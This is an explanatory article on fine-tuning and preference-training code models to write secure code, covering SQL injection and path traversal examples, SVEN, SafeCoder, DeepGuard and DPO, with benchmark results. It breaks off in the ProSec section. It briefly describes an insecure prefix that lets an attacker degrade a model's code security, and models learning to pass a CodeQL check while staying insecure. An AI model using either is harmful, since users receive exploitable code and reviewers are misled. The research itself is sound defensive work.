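# Training code models to write secure code, and what happens when vulnerabilities change

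## Why code models write insecure code

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs, either from a plain-language description or by continuing code that a programmer has begun. GitHub Copilot, released in June 2021, suggested the next few lines as its user typed. Today's coding agents build and run whole applications. The code often works but contains a security flaw that lets an attacker read data, change it or take over the machine. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to remove this tendency with further training. Their methods include showing a model secure and insecure versions of the same program and rewarding it for code that passes a security check.

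### Next-token prediction and copied flaws

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words and, in code, also brackets, operators and runs of spaces. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it and repeats until the program is complete. The probability of a whole program x is therefore a product over its tokens, and training minimises the negative logarithm of that product, as He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, set out:

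P(x) = ∏ₜ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Loss(x) = −∑ₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine these probabilities, until the loss is low across a huge body of existing text and code. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to whatever a human programmer wrote next. It doesn't measure security, so if programmers usually wrote the insecure version, the model that fits the data best will give that version a higher probability too. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) notes that Copilot produces the most likely completion, which need not be the best one.

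Secure and insecure versions of the same code can differ only slightly. For example, the Python lines below remove an email address from a mailing list by sending a command in SQL, the language most databases use.

```python
# Insecure: the address becomes part of the command
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscribers WHERE email = '" + email + "'")

# Repaired: the address goes in separately, as data
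cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscribers WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

With an ordinary address, both lines do the same thing. But if a visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` into the form, the quotation mark after the x ends the address early in the insecure version, and the database deletes every row where the email is x or 1 equals 1, which is every row. In the repaired version, the database library treats the whole string as one value, so it matches no subscriber. This flaw is called SQL injection, and public code contains many examples of both versions.

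Which version Copilot wrote depended heavily on the nearby code. Pearce and colleagues gave it a task much like this one and found 6 of 25 completions vulnerable. When they added another database function to the same file, none of 18 completions was vulnerable if that function was safe, and 17 of 18 were if it was unsafe. Later models seem less influenced by nearby code. According to *SoK* (2025), which used 200 vulnerable functions from real projects, modern models tend not to reproduce a flaw when their input contains a single example of it.

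Flaws that recur throughout the training data are harder to get rid of. *Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of a human mistake reappearing in model output. The mistake is in a JavaScript snippet for a simple server that sends files to web visitors. A request containing `../` can reach outside the public folder and fetch private files. The oldest copy the researchers found dates from 2010, on GitHub's snippet-sharing service. Commenters warned about the flaw in 2012, 2014 and 2018, but others replied that they had tested the code and it was safe, probably because browsers remove the `../` before sending a request. The snippet spread to Stack Overflow and programming courses, and an automated attack succeeded against 1,756 GitHub projects that contained the pattern. When the researchers asked popular chatbots for this kind of file server,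 76 of 80 answers were exploitable. Those chatbots, which included GPT-3.5, are now old, and the study could not tell which copies of the snippet had influenced them most.

*Cracks in The Stack* (2025), which screens a large public training set for potentially vulnerable code, warns that flawed output from one model can also end up in the training data of another. Models can also learn practices that are no longer secure. Pearce and colleagues found that Copilot kept suggesting MD5, a scrambling function once considered adequate for protecting passwords, because old and unmaintained code still uses it.

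### Weakness classes and disclosed vulnerabilities

SQL injection is a weakness class, meaning a type of security flaw. The American non-profit MITRE numbers these classes in its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), where SQL injection is CWE-89 and path traversal, the file-server mistake, is CWE-22. A disclosed vulnerability is a specific flaw in a specific product, with a publication date and an identifier from a separate list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). For example, CVE-2023-34362, published in June 2023, is an SQL injection flaw in the file-transfer product MOVEit Transfer. One class can cover any number of disclosed vulnerabilities. Akhoundali and colleagues first noticed their snippet in two prominent projects and obtained two CVEs, both for the same weakness class.

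A model can learn to keep user input out of SQL commands and apply that habit to new programs, but its training data cannot teach it that a particular version of a library is dangerous if the danger was discovered after the data ended.

### How developers adapt and check a model

Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining, on a very large general corpus, comes first and costs the most. Fine-tuning then continues training from the pretrained weights on a smaller, targeted dataset. In the simplest form, each example pairs an instruction with a good answer, and the loss given above is computed on the answer. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an instruction that asks for a function to generate an RSA encryption key. The secure answer uses 2,048 bits and the insecure one 1,024, which is too short. Training on the secure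 answer makes "2048" more probable at that point. Because the model uses the same weights for every task, fine-tuning for security can make it worse at something else, and developers have to check for that.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that takes less memory and computing time than training all of a model's weights. Most of those weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA (up to a scaling factor). If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B of size 4,096 × 16 and A of size 16 × 4,096, LoRA trains only about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent as many. A developer can also store the small matrices separately and remove or replace them later. However, BA can express only a restricted kind of change to W.

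A static analyser looks for insecure patterns in source code without running it. CodeQL, the GitHub analyser used most often in this research, builds a graph of the program's structure and runs queries over it. One query might check whether text from a web request can reach a database command unprotected, which would catch the insecure line above. The method is fast enough to check thousands of programs, but it finds only what somebody has written a query for. It also has trouble determining some properties, such as the size of memory buffers, and can raise false alarms. It can miss many weaknesses that people find. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of Copilot programs in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and human inspectors found it in 73.84%.

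A functional test runs the program and checks that it does its job. For the mailing list, the test might enter two addresses, remove one and confirm that the other is still there. Both versions of the code pass. A security test supplies the attacker's input instead and checks that the table still exists, and only the repaired version passes. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that 29.2% of the functionally correct programs from four open-weight models failed the security tests on a benchmark that runs both kinds. Security tests alone are not enough either, because a program that does nothing will pass them.

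### The first measurements

Pearce and colleagues made the first systematic study of the problem in August 2021. They wrote 89 incomplete programs, each at a point where a careless completion would introduce a known weakness, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The rate varied by type of weakness. It was 19% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page, and 60% for path traversal.

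The 40% comes from situations the researchers chose because a flaw was possible, so it is not an estimate for everyday code. They also checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted and did not check whether it worked, so a program that had a different vulnerability or didn't work could still count as safe.

In a smaller study, *How Secure is Code Generated by ChatGPT?*, Khoury, Avila and colleagues (2023) tested a version of ChatGPT from the GPT-3.5 series. They requested 21 short programs in five languages, each with a particular attack in mind, and only 5 were secure at the first attempt. Later papers, including He and Vechev's, report this result as 16 of 21 cases below minimal security standards. After the researchers asked further questions, ChatGPT produced secure versions of 7 of those 16. With 21 programs and one set of judges, the study is closer to a collection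 of case studies than a measurement. Newer models do better, but Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven families and found none that had closed the gap between working code and secure code.

### Why a reminder in the prompt is not enough

Users can ask for secure code, but they have to know to ask, and often what to ask for. In one of Khoury and colleagues' cases, ChatGPT wrote a program that stored passwords without any protection. When asked whether this was good practice, it said no and supplied a version with proper hashing. A beginner would be unlikely to ask that question. Experienced developers may not ask either, since security is typically not their main objective, as *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) notes. The same study describes a model that delivered code even though it had added a comment calling the code highly insecure for a real application.

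A general reminder also doesn't specify which danger matters. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) asked the open-weight model QwQ 32B for a function that greets a user by name on a web page. A secure version neutralises any script hidden in the name. The model was told to write secure code, but it stripped the spaces around the name and left the vulnerability in place. Naming the danger helps. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that, across six commercial models, 84.3% of code was safe with a general request for security and 95.4% with guidance on the weaknesses relevant to each task. Few users could write that guidance themselves. With older models, a reminder sometimes didn't help at all. When Pearce and colleagues added "in a secure manner" to the SQL prompt, 10 of 25 completions were vulnerable,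 compared with 6 without the phrase, though with samples this small the difference may be chance. The chatbots that Akhoundali and colleagues tested still produced an exploitable file server 56 times out of 80 when asked for a secure one.

Security reminders can also make a model's code less likely to work. When Wang and colleagues added security instructions to LiveCodeBench, a set of general programming problems, the share solved fell by 6.2 percentage points for OpenAI's O3 and 4.1 points for O4-mini. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) likewise reports fewer vulnerabilities but some harm to functionality when the prompt contains explicit security requirements.

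This loss of function looks smaller in the newest agents. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 450 tasks built from real vulnerabilities, with and without one sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". With that sentence, the share of GPT-5.6-Sol's programs that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share that worked fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Two other models gained 15.6 and 16.9 points with no loss of function, and the fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gained barely one point. But even the best agent failed to produce working, secure code for more than half the tasks, and the reminder hardly helped where the defence depends on a policy the task doesn't state, such as which data a reply may reveal.

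The size of these gains suggests that current models can write much more secure code than they do when nobody asks for it. Models still write insecure code for some tasks after a reminder, which suggests that they also lack some of the necessary knowledge. Further training might address both problems. Can it make secure code the default, and does the improvement last as new vulnerabilities appear?

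## Supervised fine-tuning on secure and insecure code

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers prepared in advance. For security, the training data usually comes from vulnerability fixes in GitHub projects, whose histories keep the function from before and after the fix. The two versions do the same job, but only the later one is secure. Since 2023, researchers have tried several ways to build a loss from such pairs and several ways to get more pairs.

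### A prefix for a frozen model

SVEN, which He and Vechev published in 2023, leaves all of the model's weights unchanged. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, computes a block of numbers for each token, called its hidden state, and uses the hidden states of all earlier tokens to predict the next one. SVEN inserts a short series of extra hidden states, the prefix, before the first token and trains only those. The prefix works much like an instruction at the top of the file, but it doesn't correspond to any words, so training can adjust it in steps as small as necessary. It contains about 0.1% as many numbers as the model has weights. Training took less than three hours even for a model with more than six billion weights.

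He and Vechev trained two prefixes together, one for secure code and one for insecure code. A developer who wants safer output attaches only the secure prefix. The insecure prefix shows how much an attacker could reduce the security of a model's code while keeping the code functional. It also serves as a contrast to the secure prefix during training.

Each training program has a label c, secure or insecure, and a mask with one entry per token. The entry mₜ is 1 where the repair changed the code and 0 everywhere else. In one pair, for example, the repair adds a call to `markupsafe.escape`, a function that neutralises scripts hidden in a user's text. That call makes the program secure, and the rest of the function has no bearing on security. The loss has three terms, where "; c" means that the model runs with the prefix for c:

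Conditional loss = −∑ₜ mₜ · log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; c)

Contrastive loss = −∑ₜ mₜ · log [ P(xₜ | …; c) / ( P(xₜ | …; c) + P(xₜ | …; not c) ) ]

KL loss = ∑ₜ (1 − mₜ) · KL( P(· | …; c) ‖ P(· | …) )

The conditional loss is the ordinary training loss restricted to the changed code. It makes the call to `markupsafe.escape` more probable when the secure prefix is attached. The contrastive loss compares the two prefixes on the same token. If both give the token the same probability, the fraction is ½ and the loss is 0.69. The loss approaches zero only when the token is far less likely with the wrong prefix than with the right one. The KL loss applies to the unchanged code. It uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to keep the model with the prefix close to the original model on code unrelated to security. For a model with 2.7 billion weights,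 He and Vechev multiplied the contrastive loss by 4 and the KL loss by 1.6 before adding the three losses.

When a repair only adds text, the insecure version contains no changed characters to mark. He and Vechev therefore marked individual characters in secure programs and whole lines in insecure ones. This worked better than marking characters in both or lines in both.

SVEN was tested on 18 short programming tasks from the nine weakness classes in its training data. The main measure was the security rate, the share of generated programs that CodeQL classified as secure, whether or not they worked. For CodeGen, an open model with 2.7 billion weights, the security rate rose from 59.1% to 92.3% with the secure prefix and fell to 36.8% with the insecure one. In one task, the model has to write a C program that returns an entry from an array of three numbers. The lines below show the typical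 difference.

```c
if (i < 3) return id_sequence[i];             // original model
if (i < 3 && i >= 0) return id_sequence[i];   // with the secure prefix
```

The original line accepts a negative index, which makes the program read memory before the start of the array. Writing the comment "The following code is secure" above the task gave no control over the security of this model's code.

He and Vechev discarded duplicates and programs that did not compile before counting, so the 92.3% is the share of the remaining programs that were secure, not the chance that a single request returns secure code. If a model returned the same secure program twenty times and five different insecure ones, its security rate would be one in six. They also measured correctness on a separate set of problems, so the figure doesn't show how many of the secure programs worked.

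### Training on the tokens that differ

SVEN was designed for models that continue a file. SafeCoder, from the instruction-tuning paper by He and colleagues, is for models that follow instructions, and it changes the model's own weights. The researchers trained all the weights of the smaller models and used LoRA for those with seven billion parameters.

Each security example consists of an instruction i, a secure program and an insecure program. A standard text-comparison tool finds the tokens that differ, and these get a mask value of 1. SafeCoder then computes one loss on each program:

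Secure loss = −∑ₜ mₜ · log P(oₜ | o₁, …, oₜ₋₁, i), over the secure program

Insecure loss = −∑ₜ mₜ · log(1 − P(oₜ | o₁, …, oₜ₋₁, i)), over the insecure program

The secure loss falls as the secure tokens become more probable, and the insecure loss, an unlikelihood loss, falls as the insecure tokens become less probable. The unlikelihood loss serves the same purpose as SVEN's contrastive loss but requires only one model.

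In the RSA example from the previous section, the secure program contains `RSA.generate(bits=2048)`, the insecure one contains `RSA.generate(bits=1024)`, and the rest of the code is the same. Suppose each number is a single token and the model strongly prefers 1024 at first. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the losses are calculated from them using the formulas with natural logarithms.

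| | P("2048") | P("1024") | Secure loss | Insecure loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| After training | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The line that imports the RSA library has a mask of 0, so it contributes nothing to either loss. Without the mask, its tokens would count toward the insecure loss, because the insecure program contains the same line. If the model correctly gave one of those tokens a probability of 0.95, the insecure loss there would be −log(0.05), or about 3.0. That is more than three times the loss on "1024", so training would most strongly discourage code that has nothing wrong with it. In SafeCoder's data, the changes cover about 9% of the tokens in programs that average 367 tokens, so all the training signal about security comes from roughly 33 tokens per program.

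Training on the RSA pair makes "2048" more likely after `bits=` in similar code. The reason for this length is that shorter keys have become too easy to break, but nothing in the loss reflects that. If the recommended length rose, the pair would teach the wrong number.

He and colleagues mixed the security examples with ordinary instruction data, using 33,000 programming exercises for code models and 18,000 chatbot conversations for general-purpose models. Each training step draws an example at random from the combined set. Ordinary examples use the standard loss over the whole answer, while security examples use the two masked losses. Because ordinary examples far outnumber security examples, the security training adds little computation.

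The researchers then compared models tuned on the ordinary data alone with models tuned on the mixture. They used 60 security tasks, with 100 programs per task, and again checked the programs with CodeQL. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval, which is the share of its short programming problems that a model solves at the first attempt, as judged by functional tests.

| Model | Security rate, ordinary tuning | Security rate, SafeCoder | HumanEval, ordinary tuning | HumanEval, SafeCoder |
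|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2 | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

SafeCoder raised the security rate by 21 to 30 percentage points. In one JavaScript path-traversal task, StarCoder-1B wrote no secure programs before SafeCoder and only secure ones after it. Ordinary instruction tuning improved the rates slightly on average, but it could make security worse on particular tasks. In a task about opening a web link in a new window, 98.9% of StarCoder-1B's programs were secure before any tuning, 14.1% after ordinary tuning, and 100% with SafeCoder.

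He and colleagues describe the improvement as "security-for-free". That is slightly generous, since all six models lost between 0.9 and 2.7 points on HumanEval. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, five of the six did as well as before or better, so the loss in coding performance was small on these tests. Later researchers who measured security and function on the same programs got much less favourable results. The security gains also largely disappear for weakness classes that the training data left out. Later sections cover both findings.

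The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. StarCoder-1B's security rate fell from 92.1% to 79.9% without the masks and to 87.0% without the insecure loss. Phi-2's rate fell by about 11 points without the masks and 12 without the insecure loss. Training on insecure examples therefore helps, though how much depends on the model. Without the insecure loss, StarCoder-1B kept about 24 of its 29 points of improvement and Phi-2 only 9 of 21.

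SafeCoder has to be part of instruction tuning from the start. He et al. left open how to repair a model that has already been instruction-tuned, which is the problem facing anyone who wants to update an existing chatbot.

### Finding enough examples

Good pairs of vulnerable and fixed code are scarce. He and Vechev began with three existing collections of vulnerability fixes and found many entries unusable. One collection listed a change as a path-traversal fix because its description contained the words "path" and "fix", though the programmer had only renamed a directory. Other changes combined a repair with unrelated tidying, or used a safety check that exists only inside one project. They inspected the entries by hand and kept 803 pairs, or 1,606 programs in C, C++ and Python. When they instead trained SVEN on 15,207 unchecked pairs from the same collections, about 19 times as many, it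 did worse on both security and correctness than with the checked pairs.

For SafeCoder, He and colleagues automated the search. They started from more than 145 million commits, the recorded changes in public GitHub projects. A filter kept commits that touched no more than 40 lines in 2 files and had messages containing keywords for a weakness class, which left about 150,000. CodeQL managed to analyse the project before and after the commit for about 25,000 of these. Most of the others failed because software they depended on was missing. The researchers accepted a commit as a repair if CodeQL reported a given weakness before it and none after it, which gave them 1,211 samples. Two weakness classes dominated, so the researchers removed some of their samples. They also removed a few that CodeQL had probably misjudged and added 10 examples for a class with too little variety. The final set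 has 465 examples, from 23 weakness classes and six languages. GPT-4 wrote the instructions and was told not to mention security.

Fewer than one commit in 100,000 was kept, and the resulting examples are unevenly spread across vulnerability classes. Cross-site scripting has 76, while one class about file permissions has only one. To partly compensate, He and colleagues repeated examples until every combination of class and language had at least 20, or 40 for general-purpose models. They also added SVEN's hand-checked pairs, for a total of 1,268 examples. The new data mattered more than any other ingredient. With SVEN's pairs alone, StarCoder-1B reached only 74.1% and did poorly on the classes those pairs lacked.

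CodeQL was therefore used both to select most of the new training examples and to grade the test. A model trained this way may partly learn to write code that CodeQL does not flag, which can still be insecure.

A dataset can be much larger if it doesn't have to consist of clean pairs of secure and insecure code. Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, collected 14,622 C and C++ files from 4,900 vulnerability-fixing commits. They fine-tuned CodeGen2-7B and CodeLlama-7B on these files without a mask or insecure counterparts. With LoRA, the security rate rose by 0 to 2.8 percentage points.

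The researchers then cut the same commits into smaller pieces. The best result in C came from training CodeGen2 on the blocks of code around each change, which raised the share of its compiling programs that were secure from 56.0% to 62.4%. The best result in C++ came from training CodeLlama on whole functions, which raised its share from 59.7% to 65.1%. The C++ figure is misleading because CodeLlama also produced fewer programs that compiled, 527 out of 780 instead of 643, and its number of secure programs fell from 384 to 343. In C, CodeGen2's number of secure programs rose from 403 to 444. Among the failed programs that the researchers examined, the most common fault was using a name that the program had never defined. Functions taken out of their projects often contain such names too, so the models may have learned this from the training data.

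Some of what the models learned from the files was useful. On a C task that involved reading from an array, CodeGen2 wrote 16 secure programs before fine-tuning and 19 after, and the training files contained 88 snippets with a similar check on the index. Overall, though, fine-tuning on thousands of repaired files improved security far less than fine-tuning on SafeCoder's 1,268 short examples. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models. The masks can't fully explain the difference, since StarCoder-1B improved by 17 points without them. Careful selection and short, self-contained examples probably matter as well.

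Another option is to have a stronger model write the examples. HexaCoder, a 2024 method by Hajipour and colleagues, generates secure examples with CodeQL as a guide. For *Secure-Instruct* (2025), Li, Rabbi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet MITRE's descriptions of 44 weakness classes and asked for programs containing each flaw. Two static analysers, CodeQL and SonarQube, both found the flaw in only 475 of the 1,560 programs. The two models wrote five repairs for each of these, and 856 pairs remained after further checks and the removal of near-copies of the test tasks. In a simpler version, the researchers asked directly for secure programs and kept those that neither analyser flagged. This gave 15,600 programs for about $224 in model fees.

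The larger set of secure programs worked better than the pairs. On a test with 93 tasks, it raised CodeLlama-7B's security rate from 47.6% to 69.8%, while the pairs raised it to 64.4%. The paper reports the larger set's gain as 46.6% relative to the starting rate, which is 22.2 percentage points. Mistral-7B improved from 51.5% to 66.4% and CodeGen2-7B from 48.8% to 57.0%. The secure set's advantage came from its size. When the researchers cut it to about the size of the paired set, the two did about equally well, with the pairs 2.5 points ahead for CodeLlama and 2.8 points behind for StarCoder-1B. In SafeCoder's tests, too, the value of insecure examples varied with the model.

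This test also used CodeQL, but the researchers manually checked 291 of the programs it had passed and found all of them secure. On another benchmark, which runs functional and security tests on the same program, CodeLlama's secure-and-correct rate, the share of programs that pass both kinds of test, rose from 8.9% to 22.9%. This is a large improvement, though more than three quarters of the programs still failed at least one kind of test.

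Synthetic data has an advantage when vulnerabilities change, because work can start from a description of a new weakness class, before enough programmers have made the mistake and fixed it. The method depends on the stronger model interpreting the description correctly, and on the analysers, which miss any flaw they have no rule for.

### Keeping the model useful

SVEN's KL loss is meant to protect the model's other abilities, and He and Vechev tested different weights for it. The model solved fewer ordinary programming problems when the weight was too low, and its code was less secure when the weight was too high, because the prefix could barely change its behaviour. At the chosen weight, the secure prefix lowered CodeGen-2.7B's HumanEval score from 14.0% to 11.7% with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts, the scores were almost equal, at 41.6% and 41.0%.

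SafeCoder has no KL loss and relies on the ordinary instruction data to preserve general ability. He et al. compared it with a version of SVEN adapted to the same training data, trying eight different weights for SVEN's KL loss. At every weight, SVEN traded some security for correctness or the reverse, while SafeCoder did well on both. The ordinary data has the advantage that it can teach the model new skills, whereas a KL loss can only preserve existing ones.

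*DEEPGUARD* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the KL loss again and adds information from inside the network. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers and predicts the next token from the last layer's output alone. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's hidden states to recognise vulnerable code. In four of five models, the classifier was more confident in a middle layer than in the last one. For Seed-Coder-8B, its confidence peaked at 0.9995 in the ninth of 32 layers and was 0.857 in the last. This suggests that the network computes information about security that the last layer partly loses.

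DeepGuard combines the hidden states of the last four layers and passes them to a small network, the security analyser, which gives each token a score between 0 and 1. Averaging over a program gives its score s. Training uses pairs, and its security loss is

Security loss = max(0, Δ − (s_secure − s_insecure))

where Δ is a margin that the developer chooses. If Δ were 0.5 and the two programs scored 0.7 and 0.4, for example, the loss would be 0.2. It reaches zero once the secure program leads by the full margin. The total loss adds the ordinary loss on the secure program and a KL loss that keeps the model near its original state. LoRA supplies the trainable weights.

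DeepGuard also intervenes when the model writes code. During training, it keeps a tally for every token in the vocabulary, which goes up when the token appears in secure programs and down when it appears in insecure ones. The analyser scores each request once, when it arrives. The lower that score, the more strongly DeepGuard favours "secure" tokens throughout the answer. It adds a number between −1 and 1 to each token's raw score before the model converts these raw scores into probabilities. The maximum adjustment multiplies a token's probability relative to an unadjusted token by about 2.7. In a task about running system commands, this lowered the probability of `f`, which begins a Python string that can mix user input into a command, and raised that of `subprocess`, a library with safer ways to run one.

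For Seed-Coder-8B, the whole system raised the secure-and-correct rate from 61.8% to 80.7%. Huang and colleagues then removed its parts in turn:

| Version of Seed-Coder-8B | Working programs (pass@1) | Secure share of working programs | Secure-and-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.9% | 72.8% | 61.8% |
| Full DeepGuard | 86.6% | 93.2% | 80.7% |
| Without the KL loss | 74.1% | 98.5% | 73.0% |
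| Without the adjustment during writing | 84.8% | 72.5% | 61.5% |

Without the KL loss, almost every working program was secure, but far fewer programs worked. This version would look better if judged only on security. The secure-and-correct rate shows the drop in usable programs because it counts only those that are both secure and correct.

More surprisingly, the last row shows that with the adjustment switched off, the fine-tuned model was no more secure than the original. The measured gain on this model therefore depended on the token adjustment. The security loss may be part of the reason, because it can fall when the analyser gets better at separating the two programs, even if the model's choice of tokens stays the same. The layer measurements don't fully support the design either, because the signal was strongest in the ninth layer, which is not among the four that DeepGuard reads.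 Still, using four layers did better than using only the last one, which gave a secure-and-correct rate of 73.8%.

The adjustment also affects code without security problems, because tokens such as `f` are usually harmless. Seed-Coder-8B solved 77.4% of HumanEval problems originally, 72.1% with DeepGuard, and 79.6% with DeepGuard's weights but no adjustment. A developer can switch the adjustment off for ordinary work, but judging by the table, doing so also removes the protection.

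### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

Huang and colleagues also tried adding a plain security instruction to the prompt, with no training. This raised Seed-Coder-8B's secure-and-correct rate from 61.8% to 74.5%, about two thirds of DeepGuard's gain, but lowered the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's rate from 69.6% to 62.3%. Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile therefore depends on the model and the quality of the prompt.

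*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning on larger and more recent models, though none from the current generation. The researchers used ten tasks, each built around one weakness class, in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go. They tested three prompting methods. The first gave the model an insecure solution with an instruction not to write code like it. The second listed security practices, such as validating input. In the third, the model wrote its own detailed prompt for secure coding and then followed it. For fine-tuning, the researchers wrote secure solutions and confirmed that CodeQL found no vulnerabilities in them. They fine-tuned each model separately for each language, using 54 examples per run.

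On average, the self-written prompt worked best of the three for every model, and showing an insecure solution worked worst. The table compares the self-written prompt with fine-tuning. The severity columns weight each weakness by how dangerous it is, so command injection (9.8 out of 10) counts more than an error message that reveals internal details (5.4).

| Model | Drop in severity, self-written prompt | Drop in severity, fine-tuning | Drop in flawed programs, self-written prompt | Drop in flawed programs, fine-tuning |
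|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 81% | 54% | 66% |
| o4-mini | 56% | 76% | 42% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59% | 81% | 46% | 63% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B Distill | 53% | 83% | 40% | 68% |

Fine-tuning performed best overall for all four models, by the widest margin for DeepSeek and the narrowest for GPT-4.1. For GPT-4.1 in Python, however, the self-written prompt reduced severity by 88%, compared with 83% for fine-tuning. Many programs also remained flawed. In JavaScript, 90% of GPT-4.1's original programs contained at least one weakness, and a 64% reduction leaves about a third of the programs flawed.

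The comparison favours fine-tuning, however, because the fine-tuned models had trained on secure solutions to the same ten tasks used in the test, while the prompted models had not seen any. The result shows that a few dozen examples can change how a large commercial model handles familiar tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about new ones.

Even with this advantage, fine-tuning did not remove every weakness. SQL injection, whose repair hardly varies from one program to the next, disappeared from all four models' programs, but it also disappeared with the self-written prompt. Path traversal fell by 87% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 62% for GPT-4.1. Improper input validation, where the right check depends on what the program expects, fell by only 33% for o4-mini. Some repairs created new problems of this kind because the input checks a model added were faulty.

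The researchers could not fine-tune GPT-5, the newest model in their study, because OpenAI's platform did not offer fine-tuning for it, and still did not when they last checked in November 2026. With the self-written prompt, the severity of the weaknesses in GPT-5's code fell by 65%.

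## Preference training on the model's own mistakes

SafeCoder mixes its security examples into instruction tuning, an early stage in training current models. Developers then train the model further on human judgements, test results and other feedback. *PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) points out that going back to add security at the instruction stage means retraining the model, which is expensive and may lose what the later training achieved.

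Applying SafeCoder to a model that has already had this training can also do damage. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared instruction-tuned models with SafeCoder versions of them. On HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score fell from 79.9% to 62.1%, while the older CodeLlama-7B's rose from 26.0% to 34.9%. CodeLlama probably still benefited from the ordinary exercises in SafeCoder's training mixture, while Qwen's own training was probably better than the SafeCoder training that replaced it.

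Preference training can be a short final stage. It uses pairs of answers to the same request, and the model can write both itself, so the training changes less of what it already does well.

### Direct preference optimisation

A preference example consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. Chatbot developers used to train a separate reward model on such pairs and then apply reinforcement learning to raise the chatbot's scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, replaces both steps with a single loss. For one pair it is

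Loss = −log σ( β · log [ P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β · log [ P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. P is an answer's probability under the model being trained, and P₀ is its probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference.

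The formula comes from two assumptions. The first is that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that people prefer one answer to another with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). The second is that the goal is to maximise reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best possible model then has

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives β · log(P / P₀) + β · log Z(x). Since Z depends only on the prompt, it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and what remains is the expression inside σ. The model's own probabilities therefore do the work of a reward model.

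Suppose y⁺ is the repaired mailing-list code from the first section, y⁻ is the version open to SQL injection, and β is 0.1. The changes in this table are invented, and the losses follow from the formula.

| Secure program, compared with the reference | Insecure program, compared with the reference | Value inside σ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally probable | Equally probable | 0 | 0.69 |
| 2 times as probable | ¼ as probable | 0.21 | 0.59 |
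| 10 times as probable | 1/1,000 as probable | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| ½ as probable | 1/16 as probable | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step shrinks as the model gets the order right, from a weight of 0.5 in the first row to 0.28 in the third. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

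In the last row, the secure program has become less probable, yet the loss is as low as in the second row because it depends only on the gap between the two answers. This is a weakness because the lost probability goes to other programs, and nothing in the loss ensures that those work.

### ProSec

ProSec, the method of Xu and colleagues, builds its pairs in three steps. It first writes tasks that are likely to provoke a flaw, because only about 0.7% of a standard instruction set led to one. For each combination of programming language and weakness class, a general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, lists situations in which the weakness tends to occur, then rewrites ordinary exercises to fit them. For example, it turns a request for a Java program that finds the first non-repeating character in a text into a request for a web application that displays this character along with the original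 text. Careless code for the new task would allow cross-site scripting. Rewritten tasks must sound natural and may neither mention the weakness nor ask for insecure code.

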